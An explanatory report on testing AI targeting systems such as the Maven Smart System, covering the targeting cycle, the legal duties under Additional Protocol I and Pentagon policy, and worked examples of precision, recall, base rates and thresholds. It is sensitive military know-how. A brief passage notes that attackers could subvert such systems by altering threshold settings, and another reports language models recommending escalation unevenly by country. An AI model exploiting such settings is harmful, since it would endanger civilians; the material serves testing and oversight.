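# Accuracy and robustness testing of AI targeting systems, and tools for checking their outputs before use

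## Where AI outputs enter a targeting decision

An AI targeting system is software that helps an armed force find, identify and rank things it may attack. Its machine-learning models, trained on large sets of labelled examples, mark and name objects in images and other signals. Conventional databases, maps and planning tools join those labels to intelligence reports and lists of available weapons. The United States started its main programme of this kind, Project Maven, in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), American drones had recorded more video during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan than trained analysts could watch.

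A model outputs something small, such as a box around some pixels, a word, or a number between 0 and 1. Whether that output leads to a strike depends on what people and other software do with it. Military doctrine describes this process as a targeting cycle, and Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set goals; staffs identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission, finding and attacking the target; and someone assesses the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. AI can contribute to any of them, though Blanchard and Bruun regard its use in setting goals as more an aspiration than a reality so far.

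### One parked vehicle, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone circling over a town films a stationary vehicle beside a building. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog, describes a similar demonstration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a user could narrow a list of potential targets to one car in a parking lot. Real systems merge or reorder some of the steps that follow.

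The sensor turns light into video frames and passes them on with the time, the drone's position and the camera's direction. A frame may show little detail of the vehicle. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that an algorithm sometimes has as few as three pixels to work with.

The detector, a model that finds where an object of interest may be, receives the frames and outputs a box with a score. The classifier receives the patch of image inside the box and outputs a category, such as "truck", with another score. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an older division of the same work for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images through cloud and darkness. A pre-screening stage throws out obvious background, a discrimination stage separates real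 targets from clutter, and a classification stage assigns the target's type or even its exact model. According to the paper, "detection" once often meant pre-screening alone but now usually covers discrimination as well, so two quoted detection rates may measure different tasks.

Fusion software or an analyst combines the label, place and time with whatever else is on file, such as intercepted communications, earlier sightings, map entries and agents' reports, and passes on a target record. The classifier's label "truck" may become "truck of a missile unit, seen at this depot twice last week" in the record, with most of that information coming from sources other than the picture.

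Next, software sorts the records into a ranked list. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that users of the American system can list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The ranking is also worth testing because it affects which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on, as Blanchard and Bruun point out.

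A human reviewer receives the record, with or without the underlying video, and approves it, rejects it or asks for another look. In the American system, according to Vision of Humanity, an officer either authorises the strike or forwards the target package for further approval. How much the reviewer can see varies. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army targeter who ended up clicking "accept" on one candidate after another while seeing little of why the machine had flagged them.

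Weapon assignment uses the state of friendly forces to match the approved target with an aircraft, a munition and a route. CSIS lists time to strike, distance and fuel among the factors a user can compare. The crew or launcher then receives coordinates and an order. After the strike, more imagery comes in, and a person or program records what the weapon hit. Klare reports that the American system can review damage assessments and produce new target lists within minutes, so a mistaken damage report can carry over into the next list.

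### Advice and autonomous attack

AI used at any stage before the order to strike is decision support. It gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once a person activates it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

Testers have to measure different things for autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that labels a civilian car as a military truck attacks the car unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the label and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the first path to harm direct and the second indirect. For the weapon, the machine's own error rate is close to what testers need to know. For decision support, they need the error rate of the machine and its users together,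 which they can't get by testing the model alone.

The same hardware can fall on either side of the boundary. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to engage with the operator in manual mode and engages the selected target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. Newer software makes the boundary even less clear. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan's report for the defence publisher Janes, describes talks with Palantir, the company that builds the American platform. After a human approves the target, the software can make the connections from sensor to weapon. In one example, a message went straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm by releasing the missile. This is still decision support by the usual definition, but human control now depends almost entirely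 on the approval near the start.

### The Maven Smart System

"Maven" can refer to the Pentagon programme, which includes models for automatic target recognition, or to the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users view the output of those models alongside much other information. An accuracy figure for a recognition model therefore covers only one of the platform's inputs.

CSIS cites Manson's count of 179 data sources in Central Command's version of Maven in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Klare mentions radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) adds intelligence reports and maps. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, put the number of users at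 about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite or drone imagery. The labels appear inside yellow boxes on the user's screen, and users can validate them. According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, the display also has blue boxes, which mark friendly forces and no-strike zones.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later and let users ask questions in plain language. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), a Pentagon spokesperson said that the system can go through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action. According to CSIS, a former technology chief of the programme told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns across time. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy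 Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* reports that, according to the BBC's sources, such models helped to identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. In the case of the parked vehicle, a language model might write the paragraph that the reviewer reads, and that paragraph can be wrong even when the box and the label are right.

Until recently the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because the company refused to allow use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report from October 2026, quotes an official as saying that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*,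 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. He says the change did not disrupt operations, but test results obtained with Claude in Maven no longer describe the system in use.

Maven's largest reported use came in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US Central Command counted 1,000 targets struck on the first day, according to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*. Terrill reports that defence officials said Maven helped find and bomb over 2,000 separate targets in the first 96 hours. The White House and Stanley both give 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures count targets struck and don't show how many a model found first. Manson told Democracy Now! that the first day's total was "not exclusively down to AI".

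The claims about speed are less reliable. Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS also cites a fivefold gain from language models, but its source is an unnamed official in Manson's book, so both figures may well come from the same source. Sankar has given two inconsistent comparisons. In a March 2026 interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that planning about 1,000 targets for "Gulf War II" had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now handled twice as many in two weeks. In October, according to Clubic, he said that 1,000 strikes in a day used to need 50 people for two weeks and now need one person for four hours. His estimate of the labor previously required fell more than tenfold between the two interviews. Sankar's company sells the product, and none of these figures includes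 an error rate.

### Three kinds of error

The parked vehicle can become a wrongful target in three ways, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

A label error is a wrong name for the object, as when the classifier returns "military truck" for a baker's van. Missing a real military truck is the opposite mistake. Coarser labels reduce label errors, but they can make a model less useful even as its score improves, because "vehicle" is correct for both the van and the truck. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, working on an early version of Maven's models, found subclasses too hard and settled for two categories, people and vehicles. She stresses that the case does not represent today's algorithms.

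A record error attaches a correct label to the wrong file or to an outdated one. For example, a classifier may correctly identify a truck's type, but the intelligence concerns another truck, or the army sold this one to a farmer two years ago. Records of buildings have the same problem, as with the school in Minab that a US missile struck on the first day of the Iran war. According to an analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the school stood inside a naval compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Testing a classifier on more images will not reveal this kind of error, because the classifier's output is correct.

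A lawfulness error can occur even when the label and the record are both correct. The truck may belong to the enemy's army but be a medical transport, or it may carry ammunition but be so close to an occupied building that an attack would kill more people than the law allows. Whether an attack is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time and on a judgement about expected harm, and a category label contains neither. The Pentagon is nonetheless reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York.

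### Accuracy, robustness and the two meanings of verification

Accuracy is how closely a system's outputs match ground truth, meaning what the objects really were, as established independently of the system. A single number is rarely enough to measure it. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision is the share of its target labels that are correct. A detector that marks every vehicle in town as a target has perfect recall but very low precision. Zhou and colleagues therefore ask for a balance between the two.

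Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions change or an opponent interferes. Zhou and colleagues list changes in the target (its pose, or a turret that has turned), environmental effects such as noise and partial concealment, and hostile measures such as jamming. They classify new sensors and unfamiliar imaging conditions separately, as generalisation. The wider sense of robustness covers both, which suits practical use because a model trained on summer imagery that has to work over snow fails in the same way however the problem is classified.

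Test and evaluation is the organised process of measuring how a system performs (testing) and judging whether that performance is good enough for a particular use (evaluation). It takes place both before and after an armed force fields the system.

"Verification" causes more confusion than any of these terms because engineers and lawyers use it for different acts. Software verification checks that a program meets its specification. The law of armed conflict requires target verification, which checks that what a force is about to attack is a lawful target. A classifier can pass software verification, with every required function working and every accuracy threshold met, before anyone has checked whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target.

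### Where an output can be checked

Stanley told an audience in May 2026, as Breaking Defense reports, that he wants people and machines to make up for each other's mistakes. For that to happen, somebody has to look at the right thing at the right step, and the next step has to wait for the answer. A warning that appears while the target record moves on regardless protects nobody. The sequence offers these places to look:

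| Point in the sequence | What a person or program can check | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Before fielding | The model's labels against images with known ground truth | Label |
| Incoming video | Whether sensor, angle, weather and terrain match the tested conditions | Label |
| Detector and classifier output | The score, and whether a second model, sensor or analyst agrees | Label |
| Fusion | Whether the file concerns this object, where it came from and when anyone last confirmed it | Record |
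| Ranked list | Whether the object, or anything beside it, is on a no-strike list | Record, lawfulness |
| Human review | The original video and reports behind the summary, the target's status and the expected civilian harm | Label, record, lawfulness |
| Weapon assignment | Whether the coordinates match the object that the reviewer approved | Record |
| Last look before release | Whether the vehicle is still there, and who has come near it since | Record, lawfulness |
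| After the strike | What the weapon actually hit | All three, too late for this target but in time for the next |

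## What law and military policy require before an output is relied on

Law and policy require some of these checks and leave others to a military force's judgement. The main legal duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and restricts how the parties to a war may attack. Its drafters did not have machine learning in mind, so lawyers must work out how its articles apply to a classifier and to the people who test one.

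### Doing everything feasible to verify a target

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as the protection given to hospitals.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines how to verify targets that software proposes. He divides targeting into steps at which mistakes can arise. Lawyers or commanders decide which class of people or objects a force may attack. Someone then chooses a method for sorting individuals into that class, and the features the method will look for. The system and its user do the sorting. If nobody knows where the target is, another process has to find and identify it.

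Legal commentary on Article 57 has mostly discussed how to decide whether something, such as a bridge, counts as a military objective. Wolf argues that the article's duty covers every step. If lawyers carefully and correctly conclude that a factory is a lawful target, but the pilots bomb from so high up that they hit a similar-looking civilian factory, the lawyers' care has protected nobody. In the Kosovo war, a strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the attackers mistook it for another building. On Wolf's reading, a force must guard against label, record and lawfulness errors.

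A duty to take "feasible" precautions demands less than a duty to take every possible one. "Feasible" usually means practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf reads this to mean that a force must take a precaution if the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or real targets missed. Most rules of war don't allow this weighing. For example, a state can't justify a deliberate attack on civilians by arguing that refraining would have put it at a military disadvantage.

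He gives the example of a change that would halve a system's mistakes but take more time and computing power. On a list of 1,000 proposed targets, the change would remove 100 mistakes if two in ten targets are wrong, but only five if one in a hundred is wrong. The law might therefore require the delay for the first system but not for the second, and a force that has never measured its system's error rate can't tell which case it is in.

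Measurement matters most when a system relies on proxy features, which are signs that correlate with being a lawful target but don't make a person one. A uniform is a strong proxy, while changing phones every few months is a much weaker one. According to a 2024 report by +972 Magazine, phone changes were among the signs used by Lavender, a system that Israel used to give most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they belonged to an armed group. Wolf stresses that the report's accuracy is disputed and uses it only as an illustration. The first possible precaution he lists for such a system is establishing its rate of false positives.

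Then someone has to choose a cut-off, the share of the signs a person must show to be marked as a member of the group. In another of Wolf's examples, 99 of every 100 people who show all the signs are members, but half of the members don't show them all. If the force accepts people who show 90% of the signs, it finds more members but also marks more civilians as members. Testers can measure both effects, but they can't decide how many more members the force must find to justify wrongly marking one more civilian.

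Two further measurements follow from the duty. Wolf counts the choice of method as a precaution, so a force may have to keep the slower manual method if analysts make fewer mistakes with it than with the software. He sees no inherent reason why the software should do worse, but testers would have to run both methods on the same cases to find out. They also need to know how many of the system's mistakes its users catch. If 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers reject six of those, four wrong targets remain to be attacked.

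The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol. Wolf considers that the verification rule is likely also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed and applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

### When the target's status is in doubt

Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether they are contributing to military action. The Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual in July 2023 to direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

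A classifier's error can keep a reviewer from applying these presumptions. Article 52's presumption covers objects that are normally civilian, such as a baker's van, but not army trucks. If the classifier labels the van a military truck, the reviewer loses the reason to presume it is civilian when in doubt.

The presumption works only if the person deciding knows there is doubt. A model that has to choose between "tank" and "truck" will output one of them even when the image is too blurred to show which it is. A confidence score of 0.9 helps the reviewer only if testers have established that labels with that score are right about nine times in ten. The articles don't set a percentage at which doubt ends. Wolf asks what probability is enough to conclude that someone belongs to a class of targets, but doesn't give an answer.

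### Is targeting software a weapon that needs review?

Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It must do this before the first attack, whereas the duty to verify applies to each target.

The argument for reviewing decision-support software under Article 36 rests on the words "means or method", because the software isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. Wolf considers it a method of warfare to sort potential targets by proxy features and have people check the results. He adds that using this method may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits, if the rate of false positives is extremely high and the people checking don't correct it. If he is right, a state ought to discover such a problem before it adopts the software, which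 is the purpose of an Article 36 review. A state that reads the article more narrowly still has to verify each target, but it could use the software in war before any lawyer has examined it.

Lawyers disagree on whether Article 36 binds states outside the Protocol. In the United States, the duty to conduct legal reviews of new weapons comes mainly from the Pentagon's own rules.

Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that testing is a practical way to do such a review. He wants reviewers to ask whether they can prove that a specific system, in a specific context, does its task in line with the law, rather than whether AI can be trustworthy. He imagines software watching a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. A good test would contain thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes. Callahan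 works for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, so his employer would gain from more testing.

Callahan's argument is strongest for distinguishing military from civilian objects, because a tester can often establish what a truck really was. Proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, is harder to test, and Callahan accepts that an accuracy score can't measure it. He proposes giving a language model simulated problems, such as a command post near a school, and checking whether it suggests a smaller munition or advises against the strike. But someone has to write the correct answers, and where military lawyers disagree about what is excessive, a high score shows that the model agrees with the lawyers who wrote the test.

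### Directive 3000.09

The best-known American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

For both kinds of weapon, testers must work under realistic conditions and assume an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also look for unanticipated behaviour and check resistance to cyberattack. If a weapon contains AI, they must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements" and that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. Changes made after the first operational tests must also be tested. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing.

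The 2012 edition required such measures to "ensure" that weapons would perform as intended. The 2023 edition requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure anything about a machine-learning model. But someone now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient, and the directive's glossary gives little guidance. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

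The directive defines an unintended engagement as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. If an officer approves a strike on the parked truck because of an outdated file, and the missile hits that truck, the engagement was intended under a literal reading of the definition, even though the truck belonged to a farmer. A weapon could therefore pass a test for unintended engagements even when the record used to select the target was wrong. Article 57 covers this case because it concerns what the target actually is.

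Whether the directive applies to decision-support software depends on how the software connects to a weapon. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which appears to rule out a platform used only to view and rank possible targets. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapons that cue potential targets to an operator or prioritise selected ones. The same recognition model could therefore be covered in an armed drone but not on an analyst's computer. Software linked directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, as in the Janes example, is harder to classify. The directive relies on the Pentagon's general dictionary to define "weapon system".

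Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems, such as those that intercept missiles under an operator's supervision, are exempt from this requirement. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing chapter, so the duty to test remains. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of waivers and pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

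The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons were still in dispute in July 2026, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating them. The Pentagon had already revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. A new chapter describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report.

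A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the chapter, which is about the future rather than present practice. But moving from approving actions to monitoring them would affect testing, because a person who monitors has to notice a mistake and stop the action in time, and results from a system that waits for approval don't show whether people can do that.

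### Testing rules for software

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, is less well known but probably matters more for decision support. It defines AI-enabled systems to include any software, application or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI, so it should cover a targeting platform bought through the department's acquisition system, whether or not the platform is a weapon.

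The manual separates four sets of data. Developers use training data to build the model and validation data to tune it. Developers and testers share a test set so they can measure the finished model in the same way. Testers also keep an independent set to themselves. It must represent real operations and include examples unlike anything in the training data, and none of its examples may appear in the other sets. Without this separation, developers could tune a model to the examples used to test it.

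The test strategy must name measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Testers must assess the whole system and its users as well as the model, including whether users can predict what the system will do and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. After fielding, test organisations must support monitoring, including ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem.

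However, the manual excludes generative AI on the grounds that test procedures for it are not yet mature. In a system like Maven, its rules would cover the model that draws a box around a truck but not the language model that writes a paragraph about it. The exclusion is understandable, but it leaves the newest component with the least developed official test procedure. Callahan describes a trial that suggests why this matters, in which Scale AI and CSIS gave language models national security scenarios written by experts. The models recommended escalation more often for the United States or Britain than for China, Russia or India, a pattern that a test of general ability would not have revealed.

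The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is of limited use here because it covers methods for testing machines that act physically in the world. It expressly excludes human decision aids that don't, and refers readers to a separate guidebook for AI-enabled systems. It also says it is "not a directive", so programmes don't have to follow its advice. However, it says that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test, which is also a problem for targeting software. For example, a requirement that says only that a system must "reliably identify threats" gives testers no measurable standard.

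Britain, which has joined the Protocol, has a broader policy. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, on dependable AI in defence, covers AI across the ministry's work, including decision-support tools that don't release weapons.

NATO published a revised AI strategy in July 2024. According to Callahan, it has six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and traceability, and aims to bring all AI systems under a verifiable testing framework. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) calls for rigorous testing of military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, 58 countries have endorsed the declaration. They include the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia, China, Iran or India.

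### Who does the testing

In the United States, developers test their own models first. The programme manager must then give government testers access to the training data and technical specifications. An operational test agency plans and runs trials with independent data. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, which happens while engineers can still change the design.

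The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests under conditions close to combat. Under the Department of Defense directive, the director approves test plans for major weapons programmes and others on an oversight list, judges whether the tests were rigorous enough, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. A system that isn't on the list can reach users without the director approving its test plan.

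The chief digital and AI officer issues the department's guidance on testing AI and is also fielding AI systems. In June 2026 Stanley, who holds the post, announced that the department was building a network of AI agents for commanders, NDTV reports. His office therefore has a stake in the test results, which makes an independent test office more valuable.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of about half that office's staff. His memorandum said that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. The service test agencies still run operational trials, but the cut leaves fewer people outside the services to question a test plan, at a time when frequent software updates create more changes to test.

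### The dispute over a minimum accuracy

The Protocol, Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 test manual set no minimum accuracy for AI used in targeting. The manual leaves each programme to decide what performance it requires. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so someone is evidently expected to choose figures.

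Supporters of measurable minimums want one for each type of use, such as finding armoured vehicles in open desert with a particular drone camera. If nobody sets the minimum before the test, the people who need the system can look at the result and declare it good enough. Callahan doesn't propose a percentage, but his approach seems to require one, because nobody can prove that a system performs its task acceptably without deciding what is acceptable. His phrase "an extremely high degree of confidence" would let one honest tester pass a model that another fails.

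Opponents reply that law can't be reduced to a percentage, and their best argument comes from Wolf's reading of feasibility. Under that reading, what a force must do depends on the harm a precaution would prevent and the burden it would impose, both of which vary from one attack to the next. A unit under fire may have seconds to identify a launcher, while a staff planning to bomb a depot next week can send another drone to check. A required percentage strict enough for the depot strike might bar the unit from using the best information it has, while one loose enough for the unit would let the planners stop checking too early.

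It can also be unclear what an error rate measures. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets that a system wrongly marks, but his examples use the share of marked targets that are wrong. Where civilians far outnumber fighters, the first share can be very small even when the second is large, so a limit of "at most 1% false positives" that doesn't specify which share it means could allow a target list made up mostly of civilians.

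These objections defeat the idea of a single legal percentage for all attacks, but they are much weaker against a minimum that a force sets for one use and makes a condition of fielding. Wolf's method depends on measured error rates, and he accepts that a sufficiently bad system may be unlawful however burdensome precautions would be. This implies a minimum, though he doesn't say what it is. A model that falls below a force's minimum for desert imagery shouldn't supply target labels there. Even when a model exceeds that minimum and can be used, the officer looking at the parked truck must still do everything feasible to find out what it is.

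## How accuracy is measured and how much testing is enough

The two possible meanings of "1% false positives" are easier to tell apart in a worked example. Suppose a force has filmed 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are mobile missile launchers. A classifier flags some of the vehicles as launchers. Testers who know from other evidence what each vehicle was then sort the results into four groups:

| | Really a launcher | Really something else | Total |
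|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

| Measure | Formula | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all vehicles | 9,495 / 10,000 = 95% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
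| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 495 / 9,900 = 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15% |

The system's maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy, even though about 85% of the flags are wrong. Accuracy is high because most vehicles aren't launchers, and the system doesn't flag most of those. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would find no launchers.

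The false-positive rate is the 495 mistakes divided by the 9,900 vehicles that aren't launchers. The share of flags that are wrong is the same 495 divided by the 585 flags, which equals 100% minus the precision. An analyst working through the flags will notice the second figure, because she has to reject five or six vehicles for every launcher she confirms.

She won't notice the ten missed launchers, because they aren't on her list. To measure recall, testers need ground truth for vehicles the system did not flag, which takes a lot of checking. If they checked a random 500 of the 9,415 unflagged vehicles, they would more likely than not find none of the missed launchers. A force that checks only the vehicles the system flags can therefore estimate precision but learns very little about recall.

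### How the base rate changes precision

If 3,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the system flags 2,700 launchers and 350 other vehicles at the same recall and false-positive rate. Its precision is then about 89%, up from 15%, with no change to the model.

The general formula, with r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate (the share of real targets among everything examined), is:

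precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the first case, other vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1, so the 5% of other vehicles that the system wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of launchers it correctly flags. For 90% of its flags to be right in that case, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Developers often build test sets with a much higher proportion of targets than a sensor would meet in the field. The system's precision is 95% when half the vehicles in a test are launchers, but it would be far lower over a province where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher.

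The base rate can also fall during a campaign. If the force destroys 80 of the original 100 launchers, the same system flags 18 of the remaining 20 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so 3.5% of its flags are correct. Reviewers who learned in the first week how far to trust the system would trust it too much by the fourth, even if the weather, camera and software had not changed.

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend directly on the base rate, so they are more useful for comparing one place with another. But the false-positive rate depends on the mix of non-target vehicles. A rate of 5% might be an average of 1% for cars and 41% for fuel tankers, in a test where one non-target vehicle in ten was a tanker. Near a refinery where half of them are tankers, the rate would be 21%. A developer can also lower the measured rate without improving the model, by adding thousands of easily classified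 cars to the test.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier usually outputs a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold finds more launchers and flags more of everything else. With invented but plausible figures for the 100 launchers and 9,900 other vehicles:

| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Precision |
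|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 60 | 40 | about 50 | 55% |

Testers often plot recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is a popular summary, since it is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. It is a poor guide when targets are rare, because a false-positive rate of 5% looks small on the plot but can produce far more false flags than correct ones. The area also counts thresholds that no force would use. A precision-recall curve, drawn at the base rate expected in the field, shows what share of flags would be false at each level of recall.

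Lowering the threshold also adds cases that are less likely to be correct than the average case on the resulting list. Wolf imagines a system that looks for ten signs that a person belongs to an armed group. Of the people who show all ten, 90% are members, but for some combinations of nine, only 80% are. If a force starts with 1,000 people who show all ten signs and adds 1,000 who show one of those combinations of nine, the precision of the whole list drops only from 90% to 85%, even though one in five of the added people is not a member. Testers should therefore report precision for cases near the threshold as well as for the whole list.

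A test result applies only to the threshold at which testers obtained it. People can easily forget this, because the threshold may be one number in a settings file. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), by Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American research centre, lists changes to such settings among the ways an attacker could subvert a system without touching the model itself. A hurried administrator could do the same damage by lowering the threshold to produce a longer target list.

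### Scoring a detector

In the examples so far, each vehicle is already a separate item and the classifier only has to name it. A detector receives a whole image and has to find the vehicle too, so testers must decide when its box is close enough to count. They usually measure this by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the detector's box and the true box overlap, divided by the total area that the two boxes cover:

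IoU = overlap / (area of true box + area of detector's box − overlap)

Suppose the true box around a truck is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 600 pixels and the two boxes together cover 1,000, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. If the test requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the truck counts as found, but if it requires 0.75, the box counts as a false positive and the truck as missed. Two laboratories can therefore report quite different recall for the same detector only because they chose different overlap requirements.

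A one-pixel error lowers IoU more for small objects. Shifting the truck's box by one pixel leaves an IoU of 0.95, but shifting a three-by-three-pixel box by one pixel leaves 0.5 if the shift is sideways and 0.29 if it is diagonal. Whether such an error is harmless depends on how much ground a pixel covers and whether anyone will take strike coordinates from the box.

Detectors also have no natural count of true negatives, because an image contains a vast number of places where a detector could have drawn a box and rightly didn't. Without that count, testers can't calculate accuracy or the false-positive rate, so they report false alarms per image or per square kilometre, along with precision and recall. If the detector draws two boxes around one truck, testers usually count one as correct and the other as a false positive. Published results often give average precision, the area under the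 precision-recall curve.

When testers give a classifier image patches already cut out around real objects, its score leaves out the detector's mistakes. If the detector finds 80% of the trucks and the classifier correctly names 90% of those, the two together correctly identify only 72% of the trucks, though a supplier could quote the classifier's 90%.

Testers also have to decide what the correct answer is. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an incident during the October 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, known as Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second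 review. In a test where the correct answer is "vehicle", that detection counts as a true positive. To measure how often the software leads a force to the wrong people, testers need reliable information about who the people were, which is much harder to get than a label marking a vehicle.

### What a requirement has to state

Choosing between thresholds means comparing the harm from a missed launcher with the harm from a false flag. In its simplest form:

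total cost = (launchers missed × cost of a miss) + (false flags × cost of a false flag)

In the table of thresholds above, the high threshold misses 30 more launchers than the middle one but produces about 445 fewer false flags, or roughly 15 fewer for each extra launcher missed. If missing one launcher does more harm than 15 false flags, the force should keep the middle threshold. Otherwise, it should move to the high one.

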